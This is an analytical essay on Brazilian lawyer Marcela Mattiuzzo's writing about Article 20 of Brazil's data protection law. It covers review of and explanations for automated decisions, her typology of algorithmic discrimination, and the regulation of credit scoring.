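# Marcela Mattiuzzo on automated decisions, explanation and review under Brazil's data protection law

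## Article 20 and Mattiuzzo's writing on it

The General Data Protection Law (*Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, or LGPD), enacted on 14 August 2018 as Law 13.709, is Brazil's main statute on personal data. It binds companies, public bodies and, outside purely private matters, individuals. Article 20 covers decisions that software makes about a person with no human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit. That person may request a review of the decision and information about how it was made.

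Marcela Mattiuzzo is a Brazilian lawyer who has written on Article 20 and on algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by algorithms. In *Let the algorithm decide*, published in April 2021, she argued that the real problems with automated decisions are discrimination and accountability. Accountability here means arrangements that make someone answer for a system's decisions and repair the harm they cause. She thought critics missed these problems when they made the common objections that software judges people by the groups they resemble, or that no human being considers the case. She based her argument partly on Article 20 and partly on a clause in Article 6 of the same law, which forbids certain kinds of discriminatory processing. Both provisions are short, and much of their interpretation depends on single words.

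### Which decisions Article 20 covers

The LGPD places most of its duties on the *controller*, the person, company or public body that makes the decisions about processing personal data. An *operator* processes data on the controller's behalf. If a bank hires a software firm to run the bank's credit model, the bank is the controller and the software firm is the operator.

*Profiling* means sorting people into groups by their data to predict or judge something about them. Credit scoring is the standard example. Mendes and Mattiuzzo (2019), in *Discriminação Algorítmica*, describe a score as a forecast of a person's future behaviour, made by an algorithm that uses existing data to assign the person to a risk category. The applicant is then treated like others in that category. If the lender's system then refuses the loan without anyone looking at the application, the refusal is an *automated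 decision*. The LGPD defines neither term. Article 12 comes closest, providing that data used in an identified person's behavioural profile may count as personal data.

Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of "decisions taken solely on the basis of ..." (in the English of lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*) that affect their interests. These include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. The Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, keeps an updated text of the law, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), and the version used here includes amendments to February 2026.

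"Solely" is the hardest word in that sentence to apply. The article clearly covers a refusal that a bank's software issues by itself, and clearly does not cover one by a loan officer who reads the score, looks at the applicant's payslips and makes up her own mind. It is less clear whether it covers a refusal by an officer who confirms every score with a click. In her master's dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination*, Mattiuzzo (2019) took the idea behind the article to be that a person's involvement reduces the risk of automation, making the safeguard unnecessary. She wrote that the difficulty is telling when a human takes part in any meaningful way.

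One of the dissertation's case studies, which Mattiuzzo chose to examine discrimination, also raises the question of how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 20. From 2014, Polish labour offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A counsellor asked the person 24 questions and entered the answers, and an algorithm assigned the profile. Some counsellors showed people the standard answers, some suggested answers, and others picked the options themselves. The counsellors therefore had real influence on the result, although the algorithm did the sorting. If any human involvement were enough to exclude a decision from Article 20, the article would not cover a scheme like this. Asking what the decision rests on seems closer to the wording, and on that reading the article still applies when a person only supplies the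 inputs, though the text does not settle the matter.

An American case that Mendes and Mattiuzzo recount shows why it matters whether a decision was based only on automated processing. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 with fleeing the police. He received a six-year sentence after COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him a high risk. His lawyers appealed because the assessment was confidential and the defence had no access to it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had not relied only on COMPAS. Brazilian courts need not interpret Article 20 the same way, but a controller asked to review a decision has an obvious incentive to say that an employee also took part in it.

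The requirement that the decision affect the person's interests looks easier to meet. The sentence does not require the effect to be serious, and the list of profiles follows the word "including", so other kinds of decision can qualify. On its face, the list also covers the making of the profile itself, so a person might request review of a credit score before any lender has acted on it. Mattiuzzo was more cautious in the dissertation. She thought it was still unclear what the authorities would take these profiles to include, and how far a decision must go before it "affects" them.

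Article 20 does not apply to automated decisions that fall outside the LGPD. Article 4 excludes processing solely for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and repression of crime. A police force that scored suspects by algorithm would therefore not have to offer them a review under Article 20. The LGPD leaves such processing to a separate statute, which must respect due process and the rights of the people concerned.

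Article 20 gives few details about the review itself. It sets no deadline or procedure and does not name the reviewer, though the controller is the natural candidate. The original 2018 text required review "by a natural person", but an amendment that took effect in December 2018 removed those words, and that change is itself disputed.

### Information, trade secrets and the audit

Paragraph 1 of Article 20 requires the controller to provide, on request, clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision. A bank that refuses a loan automatically therefore need not volunteer anything under this paragraph. "Criteria" would naturally include the kinds of data that counted, such as income or payment history, and "procedures" how the system used them to reach a result. Lawyers disagree about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own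 case.

The same paragraph protects commercial and industrial secrets. The LGPD includes the same protection in its general principle of transparency (Article 6) and in Article 19, which lets a person obtain, within 15 days, a full statement of where their data came from, the criteria applied and the purpose of the processing. Article 20 does not specify when a secret is important enough to justify withholding information, and it does not require the controller to prove that the secret exists.

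As a partial remedy, paragraph 2 lets the national data protection regulator, the ANPD, audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects if a controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy. In the loan example, if the bank refuses to disclose its criteria by saying its model is a trade secret, the ANPD can examine the model, although the applicant cannot.

Paragraph 2 allows the ANPD to audit but does not require it to. The audit covers only discrimination, which leaves out many other ways a decision can go wrong. It would probably not help an applicant whom the system has confused with a defaulter of the same name. She would do better to use the separate right, in Article 18, to have inaccurate data corrected. Paragraph 2 also does not require the ANPD to tell the applicant what it finds. She can still petition the regulator about her data, and Article 22 lets people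 defend their rights in court, individually or collectively.

What counts as discrimination depends largely on the non-discrimination principle in Article 6, IX, which prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. The principle applies to all processing under the LGPD, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The words "unlawful or abusive" imply that some differentiation is acceptable. For example, few people would call it abusive for a lender to charge more to customers with a record of unpaid debts.

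The word "purposes" is a bigger problem because, as Mattiuzzo pointed out in the dissertation, algorithms often discriminate although nobody intended it, and a rule about purposes may do little in such cases. She wanted an account of why a goal can be abusive even when the developer or operator meant no harm. She also wanted sanctions to fall on whoever is responsible, since an operator may not know of an algorithm's biases and a developer may not control what others use it for. The wording of Article 20 may help a little, because paragraph 2 directs the audit at discriminatory *aspects* of the processing, which a system can have without anyone having had a discriminatory purpose. Neither provision settles whether such a finding would amount to a breach of Article 6, IX.

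Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for legal practitioners, reports that more and more consumers rely on Article 20 to learn the criteria behind decisions about them, and that there are disputes over transport apps' automated decisions. The regulator, the ANPD, has published a technical note on automated decisions, drawing on 124 contributions from companies, civil society, academics and public institutions. According to IAPP's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, it is still unclear how the right to review works in practice when an AI system makes the decision.

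### Mattiuzzo's career and her three texts

Mattiuzzo came to data protection from constitutional and competition law. She was an adviser and then chief of staff to the president of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, in 2015 and 2016, and a visiting researcher at Yale Law School in 2016 and 2017. She has a master's degree in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo, and her profile in Chambers' 2024 guide to Brazilian lawyers lists her as a doctoral candidate there.

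Mattiuzzo joined the law firm VMCA Advogados at its launch in January 2017 and became head of its data privacy and technology practice two years later. She is still at the firm, where Chambers ranks her for competition law in its Global Guide 2026 entry, *VMCA Advogados*. By her own account in the 2024 profile, her clients have included Facebook and the brewer Ambev, so she has advised the kind of companies that Article 20 binds as well as writing about the people it protects.

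Her first long treatment of the subject is the 2019 dissertation, which she wrote alone and in English. She asks what role the law should play in exposing and addressing algorithmic discrimination in Brazil. She sets out a typology, compares the legal tools of the United States, Germany and Brazil, and applies Brazil's to the Polish labour offices and to credit scoring in Brazil. She ends with a policy agenda for Brazil.

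The dissertation was written before the LGPD came into force, so its account of Article 20 needs to be read with some care. Mattiuzzo, who calls the law the General Data Protection Act, quotes the original wording of Article 20, which provided for review by a natural person. In a footnote she adds that an executive order of December 2018 dropped that requirement and also deleted paragraphs 1 and 2. She is right about the requirement, but both paragraphs are in force today, and the Câmara dos Deputados text marks neither as amended, so her questions about them still apply.

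The regulator's status was also uncertain at the time. The president had removed the data protection authority from the original bill, and the same executive order then created the ANPD inside the Office of the President, with no budget of its own and no Senate confirmation for its directors. Mattiuzzo preferred a body with its own legal personality and more autonomy. Her years at CADE seem to have shaped this view. She considered competition policy, which Brazil concentrates in one specialised authority, more coherent than consumer protection, which it divides among several agencies and the courts. Much of Article 20 depends on how well the regulator works, because the regulator carries out the audit in paragraph 2. Congress has since changed the ANPD's status, most recently in February 2026, when it confirmed the body's conversion into an agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados.

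Later in 2019 Mattiuzzo published *Discriminação Algorítmica* with Laura Schertel Mendes, the first author and a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília. It appeared in Portuguese in the November–December issue of a law journal. Mendes and Mattiuzzo ask how profiling and automated decisions can discriminate, and what remedies the literature on governing algorithms offers. They pay particular attention to the limits of transparency.

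In *Let the algorithm decide*, also her own work, Mattiuzzo asks whether automated decisions threaten human dignity and other fundamental rights. Her main legal sources are Article 20 and Article 6, IX. She states her position more directly here than in the other two texts. She wrote the paper during the first year of the covid-19 pandemic and applied its argument to that emergency. Her views on Article 20 in these texts date from 2019 to 2021, before the ANPD issued its technical note.

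## What is wrong with an automated decision: dignity or discrimination

Some critics of automated decisions think a bank that refuses a loan by algorithm wrongs the applicant even if its forecast is good, because it treats her as one of a group and no human considers her case. Mattiuzzo's defence of automated decisions is largely a reply to this objection.

### The dignity objection

People complained about being judged as members of a group long before computers. *Differences that make a difference*, an essay on profiling, gives the example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. An employer hesitates to hire her because other women have done so. "Don't judge me by my group!" she may reply. The employer could be right about women on average, but the average doesn't reflect her own plans.

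Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, set out the principle behind her complaint in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, although he did not accept it. The principle is that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual, so making decisions about people from statistics is usually wrong.

Automation adds a second grievance, because the young woman can argue with an employer but has nobody to persuade when software decides alone. Sauthier, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Human Dignity*, writes that algorithms reduce humans "to the condition of objects". She thinks people are encouraged to give up their autonomy because the algorithms appear logical and their results therefore seem beyond question. She also connects the loss of self-determination to refused opportunities, exclusion from services and obstacles to justice.

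In its strongest form, the dignity objection applies even when the decision contains no error. A person can be an exception to her group and can explain why, but a bank that decides on her loan from a profile, without a human, gives her no chance to do so. The wrong lies in how the bank treats her, so better statistics would not remove it, and the bank would also wrong applicants who get the loan.

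### Mattiuzzo's reply

In *Let the algorithm decide*, Mattiuzzo argued that it is imprecise to call algorithmic decisions unlawful because they use profiles or replace human analysis. She said profiles are only generalizations, which legal systems largely accept.

Her dissertation defends this premise more fully. Brazilians may not drive or drink alcohol before 18, or vote before 16. Plenty of 17-year-olds would drive well, and some adults drive badly, but few people protest against the age limit. Mattiuzzo explained this as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, since nobody has the time or information to assess every would-be driver's maturity. She inferred that people object to particular generalizations rather than to generalizing itself.

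A defender of the dignity view could accept all this and still say that individual judgment is better whenever it is feasible. Mattiuzzo answers with one of Schauer's examples. A vehicle hits a car at a crossing and drives off. The car's driver says it was a bus, but the company that owns all the city's buses denies it. Her passenger, Mr Wilson, who is blind, testifies that it sounded like a bus. His evidence seems direct and specific to the case, but he is generalizing too, since he recognises the sound only because most such sounds in the past have turned out to be buses.

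By the same reasoning, a loan officer who interviews an applicant and finds her trustworthy is comparing her with earlier applicants, probably less systematically than a computer would. Mattiuzzo agreed that truly individual judgment would be better if it were possible, but she did not think it was. This seems right, although an interview lets the applicant mention something the officer had not thought to ask about.

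Mattiuzzo also argued in 2021 that algorithms can adequately make many kinds of decisions based on generalizations without human intervention. If a rule is acceptable and applied mechanically, it is hard to see how having an official apply it would better protect dignity. The two problems she considered real were discrimination and accountability.

In the dissertation, Mattiuzzo limited this claim with two reservations. She wanted criminal punishment to stay as far as possible from generalization, since it would be wrong to imprison someone because similar people commit crimes. She also distinguished prediction from judgment, by which she meant weighing values and noticing the nuances of a situation. She thought programming algorithms to exercise judgment was far beyond the technology of the time. AI has advanced a great deal since 2019, so the second reservation is now weaker as a claim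 about what machines can do.

Mattiuzzo's exception for criminal law is a partial concession to the dignity view. She justified it by the seriousness of the sanctions, which suggests that a person's claim to individual treatment grows with the stakes. But losing a home or a hospital bed can be as serious as many criminal penalties, and she did not explain why the claim should be so much weaker in those cases.

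### Sound and unsound generalizations

Mattiuzzo again relies on Schauer to separate acceptable generalizations from unacceptable ones. In his account, as Mendes and Mattiuzzo explain it, a generalization is *sound* if the facts support it. It may be true of everyone, as with "all humans are mortal", or only of most members of a group. It may also be comparative. "Bulldogs have bad hips" is sound if bulldogs have bad hips more often than other dogs, even though most bulldogs do not have them. An *unsound* generalization has no such support. Examples are the belief that people born under Aries are impulsive and Cesare Lombroso's nineteenth-century theory that long arms and an asymmetrical skull mark a born criminal.

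Many credit decisions depend on generalizations like the one about bulldogs. Suppose 30 of every 100 borrowers in one district default, compared with 10 of every 100 elsewhere. The generalization that people in the district are riskier borrowers is then sound. But if a lender refuses everyone who lives there, 70 of every 100 people it turns away would have repaid.

A sound generalization can therefore still be unfair. In Mattiuzzo's view, unsound generalizations should always be unlawful, while sound ones may or may not be. The trait must also be relevant to the purpose for which it is used. Taller people tend to be older and more experienced, but a minimum height for voters would still be irrational because height has no bearing on the ability to make an informed choice. Even a real and relevant correlation can result from earlier discrimination, which makes it a poor justification for further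 discrimination.

### Four types of algorithmic discrimination

Mendes and Mattiuzzo distinguish four types of "algorithmic discrimination". They use the term for decisions based on unsound statistics, and also for some that are based on sound statistics but treat a person only as a member of a group.

*Discrimination by statistical error* comes from mistakes by the engineers or data scientists, such as badly collected data or faulty code. Mattiuzzo's dissertation gives an example from Colorado, where programmers mistranslated welfare policy into a computer system. The system cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of state law. Errors are also common in American credit reports. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which put the error rate at between 10% and 21%, depending on the kind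 of error.

*Discrimination by generalization* happens when the data and the model are both correct but the person is not typical. Mendes and Mattiuzzo imagine a loan applicant who lives in a poor neighbourhood but earns more than her neighbours. The lender's model has only her address, which it uses as a *proxy* for her ability to repay. A proxy is an observable trait that stands in for one that is hard to observe. The model gives her a bad score without checking her actual finances.

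*Discrimination by the use of sensitive information* involves data that the law protects, or proxies for that data. An example would be a credit score that takes account of religion, which Brazil's Credit Information Act prohibits. The harm extends to every member of the religious group, not only to unusual individuals. Mendes and Mattiuzzo consider this one of the most perverse types of discrimination because it automates the treatment that a group has already suffered and makes it harder to escape.

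*Discrimination that limits the exercise of rights* depends on what the data record, not on whether they are sensitive. In Germany, credit bureaus lowered people's scores when they asked to see them, because the bureaus had inferred from their statistics that people who often checked their credit information were more likely to default. These people were only using their legal right of access. In response, German legislators amended the data protection law to stop anyone from using a person's exercise of such rights against them.

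All of these except statistical error can occur when the statistics are correct. A model that is right about a neighbourhood on average will still be wrong about some residents. Members of a religious minority might really default more often, perhaps because employers discriminate against them. Germans who checked their scores might also have been worse risks, but a bureau that penalises them for checking discourages people from using their right of access. More accurate engineering corrects only the statistical errors. More information about the applicant may solve the problem of judging people by their address, but no gain in accuracy would justify penalising people for checking their scores.

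### Traits that feed back on themselves

Mendes and Mattiuzzo condemn a decision for using a sensitive trait only if the trait is also *endogenous* or the classification singles out a group with a history of discrimination. A trait is endogenous in their sense if acting on a generalization about it helps to make that generalization true. For example, employers may prefer men because they expect women to put family before work. Women then have fewer career opportunities and take on more of the work at home, which seems to confirm the employers' expectation.

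Mendes and Mattiuzzo use car insurance as a contrasting case. Insurers charge young men more than young women because young men have more accidents. Gender is *exogenous* here, since paying a higher premium does not cause anyone to crash. Young men are also not a historically disadvantaged group, so they see no discrimination in the higher price. They are less comfortable with the same price difference in health insurance because, following Schauer, they think it excludes people from something that helps them realise an essential right.

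In her 2019 dissertation, Mattiuzzo wrote that an endogenous trait is more likely to lead to discrimination, while the later article from that year says that it always does. The dissertation's more cautious claim is easier to defend, because almost any economic decision has some effect on the people it sorts.

The distinction also complicates the example of the loan applicant. Refusing credit throughout a poor neighbourhood may help to keep it poor, so address can be endogenous too, and the harm then extends beyond the unusually well-off resident. Address can also indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. In the dissertation, Mattiuzzo discussed a similar problem with universities. If an employer prefers graduates of universities with mostly white students, that preference becomes partly a preference for white candidates. Using an applicant's address may therefore involve more than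 one type of discrimination, and someone who looks only for atypical cases will miss part of the problem.

Discrimination by generalization is also the weakest category in the typology. Every profile misjudges somebody, so if misjudging an atypical person were enough to count as discrimination, all profiling would discriminate, and Mattiuzzo denies that profiling is wrong in itself. Mendes and Mattiuzzo say only that a sound classification can be unfair in some cases. In their example, the lender had only an address and made no effort to find out more. This suggests that a workable test might be whether the decision-maker could reasonably have obtained better information, but they do not propose one.

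Mattiuzzo had been stricter about such cases in the dissertation, which has five types instead of four. In one example, a woman buys a heart medicine because it also works on bunions, and her health insurer classifies her as a heart patient. Mattiuzzo treated this as a failure of the statistics, and therefore as unlawful. The article treats the similar mistake about the loan applicant as a correct use of statistics with an unfair result, which leaves its legality open. It also drops the dissertation's separate type for algorithms that reproduce the bias in their data, such as a recruitment tool that looks for people like a firm's existing, mostly male, data scientists.

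The Brazilian legal scholars Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2025) use the four types to introduce algorithmic discrimination in *Discriminação Algorítmica no Brasil*, but do not test them against cases. They call the typology innovative and note that scholars have not agreed on any classification. They also reviewed 36 Brazilian publications on the subject and found that the field is at an early stage and that many studies discuss similar cases.

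Sainz and colleagues make one significant addition to Mendes and Mattiuzzo's category, which concerned the use of sensitive information. They argue that discrimination can also occur when a system ignores such information although a fair result requires it. This makes the category more realistic, because deleting race from a dataset does not remove the effects of racism from the other variables. It also makes the category harder to apply, since a lender could discriminate either by using a protected trait or by leaving it out.

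### The covid-19 pandemic

Mattiuzzo ended *Let the algorithm decide* with the pandemic, and her references on it mostly concern hospital care. One is a Brazilian newspaper report from March 2020 that algorithms could help the country make decisions about intensive-care beds. Another is an American report from the same week that a federal civil rights office had rejected rationing care by disability or age.

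The choice of who gets a scarce hospital bed shows why Mattiuzzo thought profiling was the wrong thing to object to. A doctor who gives the last bed to the patient more likely to survive is relying on what happened to similar patients, whether or not the doctor uses software. Public health authorities generalize in the same way when they name priority groups for flu vaccination. Mattiuzzo cites a 2016 news report that 33% of H1N1 flu deaths in the Campinas region were outside the risk groups. That is a serious drawback, but it hardly shows that priority groups offend anyone's dignity.

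The danger of discrimination is easier to see. She also cites a study of racial bias in an algorithm used to manage population health, and a Brazilian report from May 2020 that deaths among Black people from the virus had grown fivefold in two weeks. Suppose a hospital's algorithm gave lower priority to patients with chronic illness, and some of them were ill because they had received worse care all their lives. Even if the algorithm accurately predicted who would survive, the hospital would still be adding to an earlier injustice. Under the typology, an age limit for intensive care would also need scrutiny for its effect on the right to health, even if older patients did die more often.

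The pandemic also produced a clear failure of accountability, though the example is not Mattiuzzo's. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn't Decide Who Gets a Vaccine*, a campaigning opinion piece, describes how Stanford's hospital used an algorithm to distribute vaccines among its staff. Only seven of the 1,300 doctors who worked with covid patients qualified. The hospital blamed "the complex algorithm", but the algorithm's designers had chosen to give priority to age, among other factors. The doctors objected to that choice and to the hospital's attempt to avoid responsibility for it, and neither objection depended on whether a profile is an insult.

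### From age limits to secret scores

Someone can accept a voting age and still object to a secret credit score. A 15-year-old who cannot vote knows the rule and why it applies to her, and she can prove her age if an official makes a mistake. The same rule applies to everyone her age, and she will be able to vote next year. Elected legislators made the rule and can change it. An applicant with a bad credit score may not know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct or how she could improve them.

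A bad score can also hurt someone's chances at more than one company. Mendes and Mattiuzzo describe the case of Kyle Behm, an American with nearly perfect university entrance scores who had trouble finding work after a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He blamed a personality test developed by Kronos and sued seven companies for using it. One employer with a strange prejudice would have denied him one job, but when many employers use the same test, a candidate who does badly on it may have nowhere else to apply.

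The comparison with age limits refutes the claim Mattiuzzo was answering, that generalizing about people is always wrong, but it does not justify any particular score. In her dissertation she located the problem mainly in the substance of a generalization, not in the process of generalizing. Yet most of the differences between a voting age and a secret score concern process: who made the rule, who can see it and how someone can challenge it. She needs accountability to cover these differences, because a score that does not discriminate could still leave an applicant unable to correct a mistake.

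Secrecy also makes the typology harder to use. Mendes and Mattiuzzo point out that it is difficult to show that an opaque algorithm has discriminated, or to prevent it from doing so. The applicant in the poor neighbourhood receives only a refusal, so she cannot tell whether the lender confused her with someone else, relied on her address or penalised her for asking to see her score.

The dignity objection survives in a narrower form. Its defenders can drop the claim that profiles are degrading and argue instead that it is degrading to face a decision for which nobody has to answer. This is close to the concern in Mattiuzzo's dissertation. Mattiuzzo warned, much as Sauthier does, that machine results enjoy an undeserved "aura of unquestioned accurateness", and observed that algorithms had no safeguard comparable to the courts of appeal that correct human judges. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in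 *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, note that different countries have been recognising a right to human intervention in automated decisions, and ask what can make a human element necessary.

Mattiuzzo's argument and the strict dignity view still disagree about serious decisions that a machine makes accurately and without discrimination, and for which someone is accountable. Her argument implies that such decisions are usually acceptable outside criminal punishment, while the strict dignity view holds that they still wrong the person. Her argument is the stronger one for a routine loan, but it is less secure for an intensive-care bed, because her reason for exempting criminal punishment, the gravity of the consequences, applies there too.

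## What explanation the law gives, and what it can achieve

The dispute over paragraph 1 of Article 20 is about whether a bank that automatically refuses an applicant a loan must explain why it refused her in particular, or only how its system treats applicants in general.

### General criteria or an explanation of one decision

The case for the narrow reading starts from the paragraph's wording, which in Mattiuzzo's translation covers "the criteria and procedures used for an automated decision". Criteria and procedures belong to a system and are the same for every applicant. The paragraph does not mention reasons, although a well-known rule in Brazil's Constitution requires courts to give grounds for all their decisions. The exception for trade secrets also fits a duty to describe the system only in general terms, because a competitor who collected enough detailed explanations might be able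 to reconstruct the model.

The first argument for the wide reading is that the paragraph belongs to an article about challenging decisions. If the bank replies only that it considers income, debts and payment history, the applicant cannot tell whether it had her income wrong or counted a debt she had already paid, so any request for review would be a guess. A comparison with European law also supports this reading. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company collects someone's data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so the information can only be general. The Brazilian duty, by contrast, arises on request and concerns a decision. Sampaio, Sampaio and Simão, in *Proteção de Dados Pessoais e Inteligência Artificial*, start from the premise that a right to explanation exists and look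 for standards that would satisfy it.

The dispute hardly matters for a simple system. If a bank refuses everyone who earns less than 3,000 reais a month or has an unpaid debt, an applicant who knows the rule and has a copy of her data can work out why she was refused. She cannot do this if the model uses hundreds of variables. The wide reading seems better, because information that gives her no way to contest the decision is hardly "adequate", but the wording allows a bank to argue otherwise.

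Mattiuzzo did not take a side. Her section on the LGPD lists questions she expected enforcement to settle, such as what a review involves and how transparent the reviewer must be, but a right to explanation is not among them. She came closest to an answer at the end of the dissertation, where she wrote that explainability means giving consumers and policymakers the information they need to prevent discriminatory outcomes or deal with existing ones, not dissecting algorithms for competitors to see. Meeting that standard would often require details of the individual case, but she was describing explainability, not interpreting paragraph 1.

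### Transparency and explainability

Mendes and Mattiuzzo distinguish *explainability* from *transparency*, the disclosure of a system's data, code or workings. Following the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, they define explainability as a description, in terms a human can understand, of how a decision-maker took certain inputs and reached a certain conclusion. A bank could explain a refusal well to an applicant while keeping its code secret, and publishing all the code might not help her understand the decision. An explanation in this sense gives the reasons for one outcome, so a general list of criteria is a modest form of transparency but not an explanation.

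Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The bank might tell the applicant that the main factors were her income and two late payments, one of which was recorded by mistake, so she has an error to correct. If it tells her that earning another 500 reais a month would have been enough for approval, she knows how much more income she needed. The question about similar cases comes closest to revealing discrimination, but she can seldom ask it because she does not know how the bank treated other people. The answer might also reveal a neighbour's finances.

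Even a good explanation is limited. If the bank tells an applicant that her address counted against her, she still does not know whether address works as a substitute for race in its model. Finding out requires an audit that compares the results for many applicants.

### Opening the black box

The American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued for much wider disclosure in *The Scored Society* (2014). Mattiuzzo reports that they wanted people to have access to all the data held about them, and ideally wanted the logic of scoring systems to be open to public inspection. They saw little evidence that this would reduce innovation, and thought the threat to human dignity justified disclosing even the code. They also wanted experts at the Federal Trade Commission to test scoring systems for bias, using the datasets, source code and programmers' notes. This testing would not depend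 on the public being able to read code, and lawmakers could adopt it even if they rejected wider disclosure.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues replied to arguments of this kind in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Mendes and Mattiuzzo summarise their four objections:

- Full disclosure may be out of the question. Tax evaders who knew exactly how the authorities detect fraud could avoid detection.
- Disclosure may not be enough. Reading a program often fails to establish how it behaves, unless its designers planned for that kind of check.
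- Some programs use chance. Anyone can read the code of a computerised lottery, but running it again produces different numbers, so nobody can confirm that the original draw was honest.
- Some systems learn and change over time, and disclosure does not make them understandable.

Kroll and colleagues preferred procedural regularity, which roughly means evidence that a system followed the same rules in every case. They thought it could make organisations accountable without exposing their secrets.

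These objections count more against publishing code than against explaining a decision to one applicant. If a bank tells borrowers that late payments lower their scores, some will pay on time, which isn't cheating. Chance plays little part in an ordinary credit score. If the model changes, the bank can keep a record of the version it used. Citron made a similar proposal in 2008, that government agencies log the rules applied at each step of a decision. Verification is a harder problem, because the applicant gets her explanation from the bank that refused her and cannot check it.

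The argument about cheating also needs evidence, because it is convenient for any organisation that prefers secrecy. Staff in Polish labour offices told the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, that unemployed people should not see the profiling questions in advance because they would fit their answers to the profile they wanted. Mattiuzzo thought a Brazilian public body that made this argument under the Public Information Access Act would have to prove that disclosure harmed the public good. A private company that relies on trade secrecy under Article 20 has no such express burden. Mattiuzzo and Machado (2022) later warned in *Algorithmic Governance in Computational Antitrust* that competition authorities using AI may come into conflict with due process, equity and data protection.

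Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected to explanations as well as open code in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that a right to explanation is hard to enforce and does not give people the remedy they need for unfair treatment. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her address still has no loan. They feared a "meaningless transparency" like the meaningless consent people already give online. They preferred better systems from the start and public bodies with the power to oversee them.

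This is a good argument against relying on explanation alone, but a weaker one for doing without it, since an applicant who goes to court or to the regulator needs something to put in her complaint. Mendes and Mattiuzzo also take a more hopeful case for access from Cass Sunstein and colleagues, which is that investigators can test an algorithm in ways that would be pointless with a human. An auditor can change the address in an applicant's file and rerun the model, while a loan officer can't forget the address and decide again.

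### Mattiuzzo's view of machine learning

Mattiuzzo ended up closer to the sceptics, concluding that transparency is not enough to prevent discrimination and that explainability is difficult to achieve. She was most doubtful about *machine learning*, in which a program derives its own rules from data, and wrote that some solutions there are "either unattainable or tremendously difficult to implement". Her example was Deep Patient, a system that a New York hospital trained on about 700,000 patient records. It was very good at identifying illnesses but gave doctors no explanation of how it reached its conclusions, which made treatment harder.

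Her pessimism is more justified for some kinds of explanation than for others. It may be impossible to give a faithful account of everything that happened inside a large model. But a bank can find out whether a higher income would have changed the result by changing the income figure and running the model again. The answer can mislead if income normally rises with other factors, such as time in a job, but it is still more useful to the applicant than a list of criteria.

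Mattiuzzo also reported Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2018 mathematical proof that simplifying a rule for ranking people can make it both less accurate and less fair. For example, if a college stops reading application essays to keep its ranking simple, disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose the chance to show how well they write. A law that pushed banks towards models they could easily explain might therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to help. But the result concerns simplifying the model itself, so it is not an argument against explaining a complex model after the fact.

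In their joint article, Mendes and Mattiuzzo did not choose between transparency and accountability tools, but they wanted people to stay at the centre of the process under any mix of the two, beginning with the choice of design team. Their advice is sensible, though a refused applicant cannot enforce it. Engineers should learn to foresee a system's effects on the world, and teams should be diverse enough to notice biases that a uniform group would miss.

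### Credit scoring in Brazil

Credit scoring is the best test of these arguments in Brazil because people had rights to information about their scores well before the LGPD. The Consumer Protection Code of 1990 gives them access to the data that companies hold on them, requires those data to be accurate and comprehensible, and limits the storage of negative information to five years. As Mattiuzzo explains, the Credit Information Act of 2011 added a right to know the main criteria used to calculate credit risk, and a right to review of decisions made exclusively by automated means. The Act also bans sensitive information and "excessive" information, meaning anything unrelated to credit risk.

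The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court on federal statutes, applied these rules to scoring in REsp 1.419.697. It held that scoring is lawful and does not require the consumer's consent, but that a consumer who asks must be told the sources of the data and what personal information went into her assessment. The company that uses the score and the one that runs the database can both be liable if they use sensitive or excessive information, or if a refusal of credit rests on wrong or outdated data.

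The ruling partly supports the wide reading of Article 20, since it entitles a consumer to learn what information about *her* the company evaluated. But the five propositions in which the court summed up its decision do not require anyone to disclose the formula or how much each item counted. A consumer could learn that the bureau considered a late phone bill, but not whether it lowered her score by two points or two hundred. She could correct the record and still not know whether the bill was why she was refused credit.

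Practice fell short even of this. Mattiuzzo relies on a 2017 study in which ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology non-profit, examined the credit bureau Boa Vista and Mosaic, a service run by its competitor Serasa. Almost all of the information came from third parties. ITS Rio could not establish exactly where a given item came from or why it had been collected, and people had no channel for contacting the bureaus. ITS Rio judged the potential for discrimination to be high.

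Mattiuzzo found several weaknesses in the rules meant to protect consumers. The system relies on consumers to find mistakes, although the bureau knows far more than they do about what is in its database. The Credit Information Act lets consumers ask for a correction but does not specify who must prove the point if the bureau disagrees. General consumer law would put that burden on the bureau. She also found no case in which anyone had accused a bureau of using sensitive or excessive information, which she blamed on a lack of enforcement. The bureaus could also have obeyed the ban on using such information, or secrecy could have prevented complaints, because people rarely sue over information they do not know a bureau has used.

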